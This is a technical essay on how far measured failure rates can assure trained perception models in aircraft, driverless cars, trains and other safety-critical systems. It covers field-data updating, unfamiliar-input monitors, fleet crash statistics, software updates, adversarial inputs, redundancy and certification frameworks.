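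Dependencies between operating conditions matter as much as the frequency of each condition. If it rains during 10% of approaches and is dark during 30%, rainy nights could make up anything from 0 to 10% of approaches. If rain and darkness are independent, they make up 3%. A detector that fails in 1% of approaches on rainy nights, and practically never otherwise, could therefore have any overall failure rate up to 10⁻³. Wiesbrock suggests testing the assumed dependencies against real statistics. Weather records would show how often it rains at night, but it is harder to find data on how often a fuel truck hides a sign in fog, for example.

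With such a distribution, a team can reweight old test results for a new airport, as long as the old tests include every kind of situation that occurs there.

### Keeping a separate rate for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose updating the estimate with field data. The component could run in *shadow mode*, processing live data without affecting the vehicle. The method counts successes and failures separately for each situation, such as a rainy night with high wind, then weights the results by how often each situation occurs. Dong and colleagues do something similar with their much smaller cells.

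With r successes and s failures in a situation, the method calculates

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1. The estimated probability of success is the belief plus half the uncertainty, so it starts at 50% for a situation the component has never encountered. If the vehicle assigns an 80% probability to rain, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

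The first evaluation simulated eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day, each with a fixed failure probability. After 5,000 cycles the estimates had converged on the true values and were least certain for the rarest combinations. The simulated data satisfied all of the method's assumptions, so this result confirms that the method works when those assumptions hold.

The second evaluation used YOLOv12, an object detector, on the 10,000 validation images of a public driving dataset. The table gives some of the results for detecting people.

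| Conditions | Found | Missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled figure barely reflects the result for fog at dawn or dusk, because only 22 of the 24,650 people appeared in those conditions. Weighting the separate estimates gives the same average of 0.653, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty. A team can use the separate estimates to recalculate the average for a different mix of conditions. If a tenth of the people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, the detector would find about 61% of all the people.

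The test results suggest that the detector performs worse in fog, whereas Herd and colleagues treat the foggy case mainly as a shortage of data that calls for more tests or restricted use. If the 65% detection rate also held in fog, the chance of detecting five or fewer of the 22 people would be less than 1 in 10,000. This calculation assumes independent detections, though, and the 22 people may have come from only a few images.

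The method also depends on the vehicle correctly identifying its situation. Herd and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes by moving some of the clear-day evidence into the foggy category. Their formulas suggest that such mistakes can create false precision, although they concluded that the mistakes only blur the differences between situations. If 1% of the clear-day observations end up in the foggy category, the estimate for fog doubles from 0.25 to 0.51. If 10% do, it rises to 0.63 and the uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.004, so an engineer would see a badly wrong figure that appears precise.

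Low failure rates are also harder to demonstrate when observations are divided among many situations. If n observations spread over K situations contain no failures, the weighted estimate of the failure rate is roughly K/n. Reaching an estimate of 10⁻⁴ therefore takes about 10,000 successes with a single pooled count, but about ten million with 1,000 separate situations. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the number of situations multiplies quickly and that the starting assumption then dominates the estimates for many of them. They suggest grouping situations in a hierarchy so that similar ones share evidence.

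However the team divides up the conditions, the weighted total covers only situations that somebody has listed.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

SafeML looks for unfamiliar inputs without such a list, by comparing each new input with the training data. Arshadizadeh and colleagues used it in a simulated platoon of automated vehicles following a human-driven one, where a neural network reads speed-limit signs. For each image, SafeML compares the distributions of red, green and blue pixel values with those in the training images of the sign the network reported.

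The measure is the *Wasserstein distance*, roughly the average amount by which the pixel values would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. SafeML then resamples the data to estimate the probability that a distance that large would arise by chance. If this probability is 1% or less in any channel, SafeML flags the image. A Bayesian network combines the flag with information on speed, distance and sensor quality to estimate how safe the platoon is.

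Without the flag, the Bayesian network could assign the same 42% probability of "fully safe" whether a sign was misread or read correctly. With the flag, a critical failure of the sign reader became the most probable state, even where speed and distance looked normal. Its probability was 54% in several cases. The vehicles would respond to such a failure by switching to a simpler cruise control.

This is a sensible use of a warning, but it is hard to say how reliable the warning is. The experiment concentrated on images that the sign reader had misread. The published cases include two signs that it read correctly but SafeML flagged anyway. Arshadizadeh and colleagues also mention occasional missed warnings, but they give no overall rate for either kind of error.

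If the chance probabilities are accurate, SafeML's threshold flags between 1% and 3% of ordinary images, depending on how closely the three channels agree. At ten images a second, that is a false alarm every three to ten seconds. If the sign reader is wrong on one image in 10,000, at most about one alarm in 100 would be correct, even if the monitor caught every error. A platoon with this many alarms would hardly ever leave the fallback, although Arshadizadeh and colleagues call it non-disruptive. A usable monitor would have to combine several images or use a stricter threshold, which would let more errors through.

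Some errors would get through at any threshold:

- Pixel values carry no information about position. A strip of black tape that turns a 3 into an 8 barely changes their distribution.
- The right answer can change while the image stays the same, for instance if an airport gives an existing sign a new meaning.
- A change in the mix may involve only familiar images. When the hard situation in the first example rises from 0.1% to 1% of approaches, each of those approaches can look just like some in the training data.

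### Updating the safety argument during use

A team can also monitor the claims in its safety argument. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) attach a *safety performance indicator*, a measured quantity with a threshold, to a claim about a system that detects traffic cones at motorway construction sites. In tests before use, the system found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or 95.66%.

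During a simulated drive, a frame violates the indicator if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, the method updates the confidence in the claim. Frames without a violation raise it slowly, and a violation lowers it at once, by more than the ordinary rules of probability would. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues chose this so that the method would react promptly to violations. The resulting confidence value can serve as a warning signal, but not as the probability that the claim is true.

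The indicator also matches the claim only loosely. A detector that missed four cones out of ten in every frame would never violate it, so confidence in a claim based on 95.66% would keep growing. The published procedure also counts a frame with no cones as a success, so confidence in the detector could grow while the car drove along a road without cones. Both problems are easy to fix, but they show how much the assessment depends on the choice of indicator.

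Ground truth is harder to establish on a real road than in a simulator, which stores the position of every cone. A car that misses a cone usually has no record that it was there. A second sensor or a later frame can reveal some of the misses, but the count still leaves out cones that every sensor missed.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance avoid this difficulty by feeding only the measured conditions, such as rain and lighting, into a Bayesian network that estimates how reliable the detector currently is. The network can lower its estimate when fog arrives. But if the team was wrong about how well the detector performs in fog, measuring the fog won't reveal the mistake.

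### What fleet records show

Crashes are much easier to notice than missed cones. Waymo's driverless taxis have produced one of the largest public records of a system that relies on trained models, and researchers have compared it with the record of human drivers.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. The rate of such crashes with a reported injury was 96% lower than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and the rate of those in which an airbag deployed was 91% lower (76% to 98%). These are strong results, but the injury crash rate at intersections could still be between 1% and 13% of the human one. The same mileage will leave more uncertainty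 about rarer types of crash.

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an independent comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. The study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger's *Rise of the machines* (2026), is a preprint submitted to a journal. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Auto Service World gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo rate is based on 64 crashes, and chance variation in that count alone is consistent with a true reduction of about 60% to 76%.

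The result also varied by city. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The overall 68% reduction therefore depends partly on where the cars drove, and shifting traffic from Phoenix to San Francisco could change it even if the software stayed the same.

Getting comparable figures took a lot of judgement. Companies must report crashes to the federal regulator but not mileage, so the study could calculate a rate only for Waymo. Human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, whereas companies had to report even scrapes. The researchers therefore kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, about 22% of the 736 crashes.

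*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers, which doesn't require mileage data. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. The share involving only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 0.12 times as often as they were hit from behind, while for human drivers the ratio is 1.

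Jang also found that injury figures need careful reading, because about 52% of the driverless cars that crashed had no passengers who could be hurt. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, and empty cars account for about 42% of that gap. Much of the detail about the crashes comes from descriptions that the companies write themselves. Jang used a language model to sort these descriptions, but it identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the recorded contact points indicated that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. Jang therefore used the contact points for the rear-end comparison.

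### A low average and a repeatable failure

In September 2025 a Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin then reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its stopped buses, some of them after Waymo had updated the software to prevent it. In December Waymo issued a recall of about 3,000 vehicles, which it carried out as a software update.

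These incidents are compatible with a low crash rate. Suppose a fleet drives ten million miles, meets 200 stopped school buses and illegally passes 20 of them. That is one bus in ten, but only one violation per 500,000 miles. If one illegal pass in 1,000 hits a child, we would expect 0.02 such crashes. At Waymo's average rate, the fleet would also have about 13 other crashes, so stopping for every bus would not noticeably change its crash rate.

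The school buses resemble the hard situation at the start of this section, which is rare but often leads to a failure. Every car runs the same software, so a fault affects every car that meets the same conditions, and children on one bus route could face it repeatedly. By contrast, a human driver who passes a school bus may have been careless that day, and the next driver will probably stop.

An average failure rate can meet a very strict target and still hide unequal risk between groups. Wiesbrock gives the example of a train that is allowed to miss at most one person in 10⁸. If it misses light-skinned people at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and dark-skinned people at 2 × 10⁻⁸, and both groups are equally common on the tracks, the average is about 10⁻⁸ and the train passes. But it misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often as light-skinned people. He argues that the limit should apply to each group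 separately. The same reasoning supports a separate limit for stopped school buses, measured per bus rather than per mile.

### When the software changes

Fixing the fault changes the software, and strictly speaking all the evidence then describes an old version. A team can keep some of it by comparing the versions:

P(new version fails) ≤ P(old version fails) + P(new version fails where the old one was right)

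After an update, the team can run the old and new versions on the same recordings and check only the cases where their answers differ. The new version's failure rate is at most the old version's failure rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. If the old and new sign detectors agree on all of 15,000 recorded approaches, the disagreement rate is below 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, and no labels are needed. But if the old version's failure rate had also been shown only to be below 2 × 10⁻⁴, the limit for the new version is 4 × 10⁻⁴. Each further update raises this limit unless the team adds more recordings.

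This method suits small changes. Retraining can change a great deal, as D'Amour and colleagues found when networks that differed only in their random seeds gave different answers on 16% of images. The method also suits a detector that only warns the crew. If the software drives the car, a different decision changes what the sensors pick up next, so the recording no longer matches the input the new version would have received. The team then needs a simulator or new road tests.

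Running totals can hide a rise in the failure rate after an update. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that CUBICS never discounts old observations. Suppose a component has 10 failures in a million observations when an update raises its true failure rate to 10⁻³. After 10,000 more observations, it will have a total of about 20 failures, and the combined estimate will be about 2 × 10⁻⁵, some 50 times too low. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest treating a major software release as a trigger to reassess the affected claims.

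Frequent updates may also leave too little time to collect evidence. A fleet of 100 aircraft needs about four weeks to complete the 15,000 approaches required to check the sign detector's limit, so with monthly updates, the evidence for each version would be ready at about the time the next version replaced it. Waymo had more than 200 million driverless miles by February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Those miles span years and multiple software versions, so the total does not establish the failure rate of any single version.

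A fix for a rare situation takes particularly long to confirm. To show with 95% confidence that its cars now illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses, a company would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation, and there would be hardly any encounters during the summer holidays.

### When someone chooses the input

All these methods assume that nobody chooses inputs to exploit the model's weaknesses, but an attacker would. If a detector fails on one random image in a million, an attacker with a copy of it has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure by trying a million random images. A search algorithm like the one Antun and colleagues used on medical scans would probably need far fewer attempts. Once the attacker finds an image that causes a failure, they can use it repeatedly.

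Let q be the share of approaches that somebody attacks, f the share of attacks that succeed, and p the failure rate otherwise. The total failure rate is

(1 − q) · p + q · f

If the failure rate without attacks, p, is 10⁻⁴ and every attack succeeds, the sign detector stays within its limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ only if fewer than about one approach in 10,000 is attacked. A team can estimate the attack success rate, f, by hiring people to attack the detector, but the estimate depends on their skill and how long they try. The share of approaches attacked, q, depends on what other people decide to do. A year without attacks is weak evidence about the next year, since a published weakness could lead many people to attack at once.

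Runtime checks offer only limited help against attacks. An attacker who knows that SafeML compares pixel values can design an image that leaves their distribution almost unchanged. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that CUBICS does not cover adversarial conditions the team has not anticipated. A team can still state a failure rate for operation without attacks and separately report how much effort its hired attackers needed to cause a failure. It would have to guess q to combine the two into one rate.

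## Choosing what must stand beside the number

If tests support a limit of one missed sign in 1,000 but the system needs one in a million, the team can add a second detector. Two detectors that each miss one sign in 1,000 would both miss only one in a million, if their misses are independent. A copy of the first detector would miss the same signs, so the team has to develop a different one and measure how often both miss the same sign.

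### Why separately developed versions fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied this problem at NASA for conventional programs. Their key idea was that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly developed version fails on input x. For a trained model, this is the share of training runs that produce a model with the wrong answer to x. Two versions developed separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the operational profile, with E for the average, gives

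P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The second step follows from the definition of variance. E[θ] is the failure probability of a single version, so E[θ]² is the result of multiplying the two versions' probabilities. The variance is added to this product, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard. Each version fails 10% of the time on hard inputs and never on the rest, so it fails on one input in 1,000 overall. But if the first version fails, the input must be hard, so the second has a 10% chance of failing too.

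| Versions | All fail, if failures were independent | All fail, in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ |

The second version makes joint failure ten times rarer than a single failure, which is useful, but multiplication promised a factor of a thousand.

Redundancy can even make a system less reliable if the system takes a majority vote. When each of three versions gets an input wrong 90% of the time, the majority gets it wrong about 97% of the time. In their journal article, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) gave a condition under which several versions are better than one.

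The outlook improves if the two versions find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, quote the general formula, in which the covariance of the two difficulty functions replaces the variance:

P(both fail) = p₁ · p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure probabilities of the two versions. If a camera fails only in glare, a radar fails only near manhole covers, and the two conditions never coincide, the covariance is negative. This is a good reason to prefer a second kind of sensor to a second network behind the same camera. But using the formula requires knowing the covariance, and measuring it for rare failures takes as much testing as measuring the joint failure rate directly.

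### What is known about shared errors

Evidence on the benefit of diversity in conventional software is mixed. Littlewood and Rushby note that Airbus flight-control systems had flown for a very long time with apparently no critical failure where diverse software was used. They also cite careful experiments in which separately written programs did not fail independently, although having several could still bring a large benefit on average. Neither the flight record nor the experiments show how much a particular pair of programs gains from diversity.

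For neural networks, a rough answer comes from 50 copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained with different seeds. Each copy was wrong on about 24.1% of ordinary ImageNet images, and two copies gave different answers on about 16% of them. Two copies always differ when exactly one is wrong, so exactly one can be wrong on at most 16% of images. Their error rates add up to 48.2%, which counts each shared error twice, so both must be wrong on at least (48.2 − 16)/2, or about 16%, of images. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 5.8%. When one copy is wrong, the other is also wrong at least two-thirds of the time.

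Some test images were much harder than others for Jordan's networks. On average they got 94.42% of test images right, but only 36.2% of the networks got one particular image right. Two networks trained with different seeds would both fail on that image about 41% of the time.

These figures come from networks with the same architecture and training data, which is a weak form of diversity, and from benchmarks with high error rates. Different data or a different sensor should reduce the overlap, but nobody can infer from the ResNet-50 results how much would remain at a failure rate of one in 10,000.

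Improving the detectors can make their failures overlap again. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging conventional programs makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. A team that retrains two detectors on the same difficult images faces a similar trade-off.

Some situations may defeat every version because none of the developers thought of them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of a San Francisco accident in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a driverless Cruise taxi, which then dragged the victim several yards. They doubt that any test set would have included such a case. They accept that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but say there is no feasible way to confirm that failures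 are independent.

### A complex channel and a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby propose a valid way to multiply the probabilities for two channels, which requires one channel to be so simple that it might contain no faults.

The idea came from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The primary channel ran on about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it was faultless. It was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary channel was hard-wired and did much less. Either channel could shut down the reactor.

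Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel contains any fault. If the simple channel has no faults, the system never fails. If it has one, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever the complex channel does. Then

P(system fails) ≤ p_A · p_B

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid because whether the simple channel has a fault doesn't depend on the demand. A hard input makes the complex channel more likely to fail but can't introduce a fault into the simple one. If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the simple channel is faulty, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands.

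In practice, an assessor doesn't know either probability exactly, and doubts about them may be linked. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, addresses this remaining difficulty. Suppose an assessor sees a 1% chance that both channels implement a wrong requirement, in which case the complex channel fails on a tenth of demands and the simple one is certainly faulty. For simplicity, suppose that otherwise neither ever fails. The assessor's average values are then 10⁻³ for p_A, the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and 0.01 for p_B, the probability that the simple channel is faulty. Their product is 10⁻⁵, but the correct bound is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1 = 10⁻³, which is a hundred times higher.

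Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term C, the probability that the channels share such a flaw, and assuming that the system then always fails. The bound becomes C + p_A · p_B, where p_A and p_B are the assessor's average values for the two probabilities. They think an assessor could plausibly defend a C of 10⁻⁷, but suggest 10⁻⁵, the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes. This doubles the bound in the example from one failure in 100,000 to two, and improving the channels can never bring the claim below 10⁻⁵.

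A trained perception model can serve as the complex channel but hardly as the simple one, because a single failure in testing would disprove the claim that the simple channel is faultless.

### Six camera channels on a freight train

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, relied on redundancy to reach a much lower rate. They designed obstacle detection for unstaffed freight trains running at up to 120 km/h, with a target of at most 10⁻⁷ hazardous failures per hour, which they associate with SIL 3. They justify this on the grounds that a collision endangers fewer people on a freight train than on a passenger train.

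Each module has two camera channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing. If either detects an obstacle, the module reports one. The researchers conclude from published results that neither kind of channel can currently achieve a miss rate below 2%, and they assume 4% for the calculation. If the channels fail independently, a module misses 0.16% of obstacles (0.04²).

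An obstacle or degraded images occur twice a day in their model. A single module would therefore fail about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, more than a thousand times the target. (The paper gives about 6 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't match its own inputs.) With three modules, the train brakes as soon as one disagrees with the others, so all three have to miss the obstacle:

(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

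This is about 300 times better than the target, even though each channel misses one obstacle in 25. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that such a system could be certified today with cameras alone.

The result depends almost entirely on all six channels failing independently. At two obstacles a day, the system can miss about one obstacle in 830,000 and still meet the target. If all six cameras missed one kind of obstacle, such as a dark object in deep shadow, and that kind made up one obstacle in 10,000, the hazard rate would be at least 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 80 times the target.

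The researchers propose a test for independence. For each image, an algorithm finds the pixels that were essential to each channel's output, and a χ² test checks whether the two sets of pixels are statistically related. If they are, the team retrains the network. But two channels can use different pixels and still fail on the same dark object. Two good channels should also often use the same pixels, the ones that show the obstacle, so the test could reject a sound pair. A direct count of joint failures would be more convincing. This is practical for one module, since a few thousand obstacles would show whether joint failures are near 0.0016. For all three, showing that the system meets the target would take about 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss, or some 3,400 years of operation for a single train.

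They also propose a way to look for obstacle types that a channel always misses. The team sorts the images that the channel recognizes into classes and draws obstacle images at random until every class has appeared. It then calculates how many more it would have to draw to find another class, one the channel doesn't recognize, if one existed. This gives a clear rule for when to stop, but it doesn't reduce the usual sample sizes. The team still has to draw about three million images to have a 95% chance of seeing a class that makes up one obstacle in a million.

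The calculation omits false alarms. Since a report from any of the six channels stops the train, a false alarm every 100 hours in each channel would cause a needless stop about every 17 hours.

Fog and snow can blind all the cameras at once. Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect that its images contain no shapes and to stop the train. They also suggest adding radar and laser sensors to reduce the hazard rate further. Given the evidence on shared errors, adding a different kind of sensor seems better than adding a third pair of cameras.

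Their proposal doesn't fit the European railway standards, which accept this use of redundancy only against random hardware faults. The researchers therefore turn to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which allows developers to count a trained model's remaining errors as failures.

### Why high assurance needs an understood design

Bloomfield and Rushby start from the same arithmetic, which shows that testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. Yet regulators certify aircraft software for functions with that limit, and the software has a good record. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute this to the other evidence that aircraft developers have. People who understand why a design works can examine it and become confident that it contains no faults, and testing then only has to support that confidence.

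They give the example of an assessor who is 95% sure that a system is faultless and then sees it run for n hours without failure. On a conservative calculation, the assessor can be at least about 96% sure that it will run for another 10n hours without failure. An observer who sees the same n hours but has no prior view should put that probability at only 1/11, or 9%. Almost all of the assessor's confidence therefore comes from understanding the design.

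Strong prior confidence also allows a fleet to enter service before testing has covered its whole life. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that a new aircraft type needs confidence for 10⁹ hours in total but will fly only 10⁵ in its first year. With strong prior confidence, 10⁴ hours of testing are enough for that year, and the first year's flights then support the second. They call this *bootstrapping*. They concede that early passengers face a higher estimated risk per hour, but consider this ethical because the risk is acceptable from the start. The argument assumes that the system and its environment stay the same, which is doubtful for a model retrained every few months.

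Developers of a trained model usually can't take the first step, because nobody understands the network well enough to argue that it has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore try to build systems whose safety depends on the model as little as possible. They divide a system such as a driverless car into perception, which builds a model of the surroundings, and action, which decides what to do. They then compare eight ways of arranging guards around these parts, and the table shows the main differences.

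| Arrangement | What protects against an obstacle that the learned perception misses |
|---|---|
| Learned perception and action alone | Nothing |
| A guard that checks actions against the same model of the surroundings | Nothing, because the obstacle is missing from that model |
| A second learned perception system that adds to the model | The second system, if it sees the obstacle |
| A conventional backup with its own sensors | The backup, if the obstacle is within its abilities |
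| Several such backups, each for particular conditions | The backup chosen for those conditions |

Only the last two can give strong assurance, because engineers can examine the backup by conventional methods. The other layers keep the backup from intervening too often. Nuclear power stations have a similar arrangement. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system takes over if both fail.

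A backup gives the learned component a failure-rate target that tests can verify. Suppose a driving system needs its backup once in 1,000 hours, and the backup fails one time in 10,000 when needed. Together they fail once in ten million hours. A team can measure how often the driving system needs its backup in a few thousand hours. To measure the backup's failure rate, the team has to test it in situations that the driving system handled badly, since these may be harder than ordinary traffic for the backup as well.

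Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, favour the same approach. If an independent safety function already protects a chemical plant, engineers can let a learned controller run the plant and even keep learning. They add a monitor that hands control back to the old controller when the plant drifts out of bounds. Errors by the learned controller then mostly reduce reliability, because they lead to needless interventions. The engineers still have to show that the learned controller and the monitor can't disable the safety function.

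This works well if a simple device can recognize danger. For example, a conventional navigation system can detect when a drone is leaving its permitted airspace and turn it back. Recognizing danger is harder on an ordinary road. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a car could stay in its lane by following a cable in the road, and use radar or laser sensors with simple rules to avoid collisions. Few roads have such a cable, and automatic braking protects less than their example implies. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current braking systems gave some protection against hitting the car ahead, but none against side-on crashes at junctions.

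### When there is no specification to understand

The demand for understanding is hard to meet for perception, because an engineer needs a statement of what a program should do in order to examine it for faults. For the drone's guard, that statement is a boundary on a map, but Salay and colleagues doubted that anyone could write a complete statement of what a pedestrian looks like.

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes the same difficulty for formal verification. Properties that concern the meaning of an input usually have no mathematical form, so formal verification often can't handle them. The difficulty also arises with conventional software. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that such software can find traffic lanes, but concede that it may also be hard to verify. A programmer who wrote a pedestrian detector by hand would have readable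 code, but still no complete definition of a pedestrian to compare it with.

For such a task, a measured failure rate is therefore the most direct evidence anyone can get about whether the perception works. This answers the claim that a low rate is irrelevant to a trained model, but it doesn't make very low rates easier to demonstrate. Bloomfield and Rushby could accept this and still reply that a function nobody can specify shouldn't be the last defence against a catastrophe.

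The two sides differ most over systems that have to perceive their surroundings and have no adequate simple guard. Bloomfield and Rushby admit to being torn between crude guards that engineers can assure and more capable guards that depend on learned perception. They suggest, among other things, that the system use its model of the surroundings to predict what the sensors should report next, and treat a large error as a warning. If a car ahead suddenly vanished from view, the system could slow down in case an unseen truck was hiding it. They expect this method to provide only modest assurance, so they still want a conventional backup.

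### What the frameworks ask for

The published frameworks differ in how much weight they give to a rate. The *Overarching Properties*, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as a proposed basis for certifying civil aircraft in the United States, contain three general demands:

- Intent: the specification correctly and completely captures what the system has to achieve.
- Correctness: the implementation meets the specification.
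- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that doesn't derive from the requirements has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is particularly hard to establish for a trained model. Engineers can list the unneeded functions that a library brings into a conventional program, but a network may learn something unintended without anyone noticing. The National Academies mention a classifier meant to tell bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

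The three properties allow for a failure rate. A team could write the permitted rate into the specification and use a statistical test as evidence of correctness. It would still need separate arguments for intent and innocuity, because a detector can stay within that rate in testing while relying on the background.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) see a wider trend towards this kind of framework for new technologies, in which regulators set outcomes and developers argue how they have met them. Their templates for autonomous systems treat the performance of a learned sensor as one claim in the argument. A separate template covers a monitor with guards for the environment, the health of the system and its behaviour. Developers must also list and answer reasons why each claim might be false, such as a hazard that nobody has considered.

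Delseny and colleagues go furthest in treating the error rate like a hardware failure rate, but their white paper lists probabilistic assessment as only one of seven main challenges, alongside resilience, specifiability, data quality, explainability, robustness and verifiability. Several of these affect whether the rate is meaningful. For example, poor data would make the measured rate wrong, and a vague specification would leave it unclear what counts as a failure.

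The National Academies want developers to divide the operating conditions into scenarios and verify the error rate in each one, with lower rates where errors do more harm. Good results in common scenarios then cannot offset poor results in rare ones, but the number of tests multiplies. The Academies also ask for a separate verification team with its own data, and suggest having several teams write the requirements independently, since agreement would suggest that the requirements are valid. Eckhardt and Lee's result suggests some caution, because all the teams may overlook the same unusual scenario.

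| Framework | Place of a failure rate | Other main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Overarching Properties | None specified | Intent, correctness, innocuity |
| ANSI/UL 4600 | No numerical integrity levels | A safety case, with indicators to monitor in service |
| Delseny and colleagues | An acceptable error rate in the specification | Evidence on the six other challenges |
| National Academies | A verified error rate in each scenario | Detection of unfamiliar inputs, well-calibrated uncertainty, continued retraining |

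Detecting unfamiliar inputs has its own error rate, which is even harder to establish. A team can hold back some kinds of object during training and check whether the system flags them as new. But the National Academies point out that nobody can know before deployment whether those objects resemble the unfamiliar inputs the system will encounter.

ISO has also published guidance on functional safety and AI across industries (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) and on AI in road vehicles (ISO/PAS 8800). The first is a technical report, a type of ISO document that informs developers but sets no requirements.

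### Three cases

**An alert with a minor effect.** For the sign detector that only warns the crew, a measured failure rate can provide most of the assurance argument. A team can complete 15,000 approaches, test fog and low sun separately, set a limit on false alarms, and watch for changes in the mix of conditions. But the minor rating depends on the pilots seeing the signs themselves, and low sun can blind both the pilots and the camera. Suppose low sun affects 1% of approaches, and the pilots and the detector each miss a tenth of the signs in it and none in other conditions. They would then miss the same sign once in 10,000 approaches, whereas multiplying their average miss rates would suggest once in a million. The team should therefore estimate how often both miss a sign before relying on the minor rating.

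**A guarded rail detector.** Suppose a freight operator adds a simple radar channel to one camera module, and either of them can stop the train. Tests on about 3,000 obstacles support a miss rate of one in 1,000 for the cameras, and an assessor is 99.9% sure that the radar channel has no faults. The product is 10⁻⁶ per obstacle. At two obstacles a day, the hazard rate depends on the allowance C for flaws that both channels share:

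| Allowance C | Hazard rate per hour | Target of 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁸ | Just met |
| 10⁻⁵ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁷ | Missed by a factor of nine |
| 10⁻⁵, with a fence that keeps out nine obstacles in ten | 9.2 × 10⁻⁸ | Just met |

The fence may be easier to justify than the smaller allowance. The calculation also assumes that the radar channel, when it has no fault, detects every obstacle that matters. If 1% of obstacles are too small for the radar to detect, the train depends on the cameras alone for those, which adds about 8 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour without a fence. The operator then needs another sensor for small obstacles, or a good reason to think that hitting them is harmless.

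Suppose a supplier claims that a camera-based model can land an airliner with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, with no backup and no pilot able to take over. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take three billion failure-free hours. Adding a second and third model would help, but nobody could demonstrate by how much, and no one understands any of the models well enough to argue that it is faultless. An assessor should reject the claim even if every test so far has been perfect. The supplier could add a conventional guard, or reduce the task until a computer can check every possible input, as one did for the simplified collision-avoidance tables. If neither is possible, the landing should stay with the crew or a conventional system.
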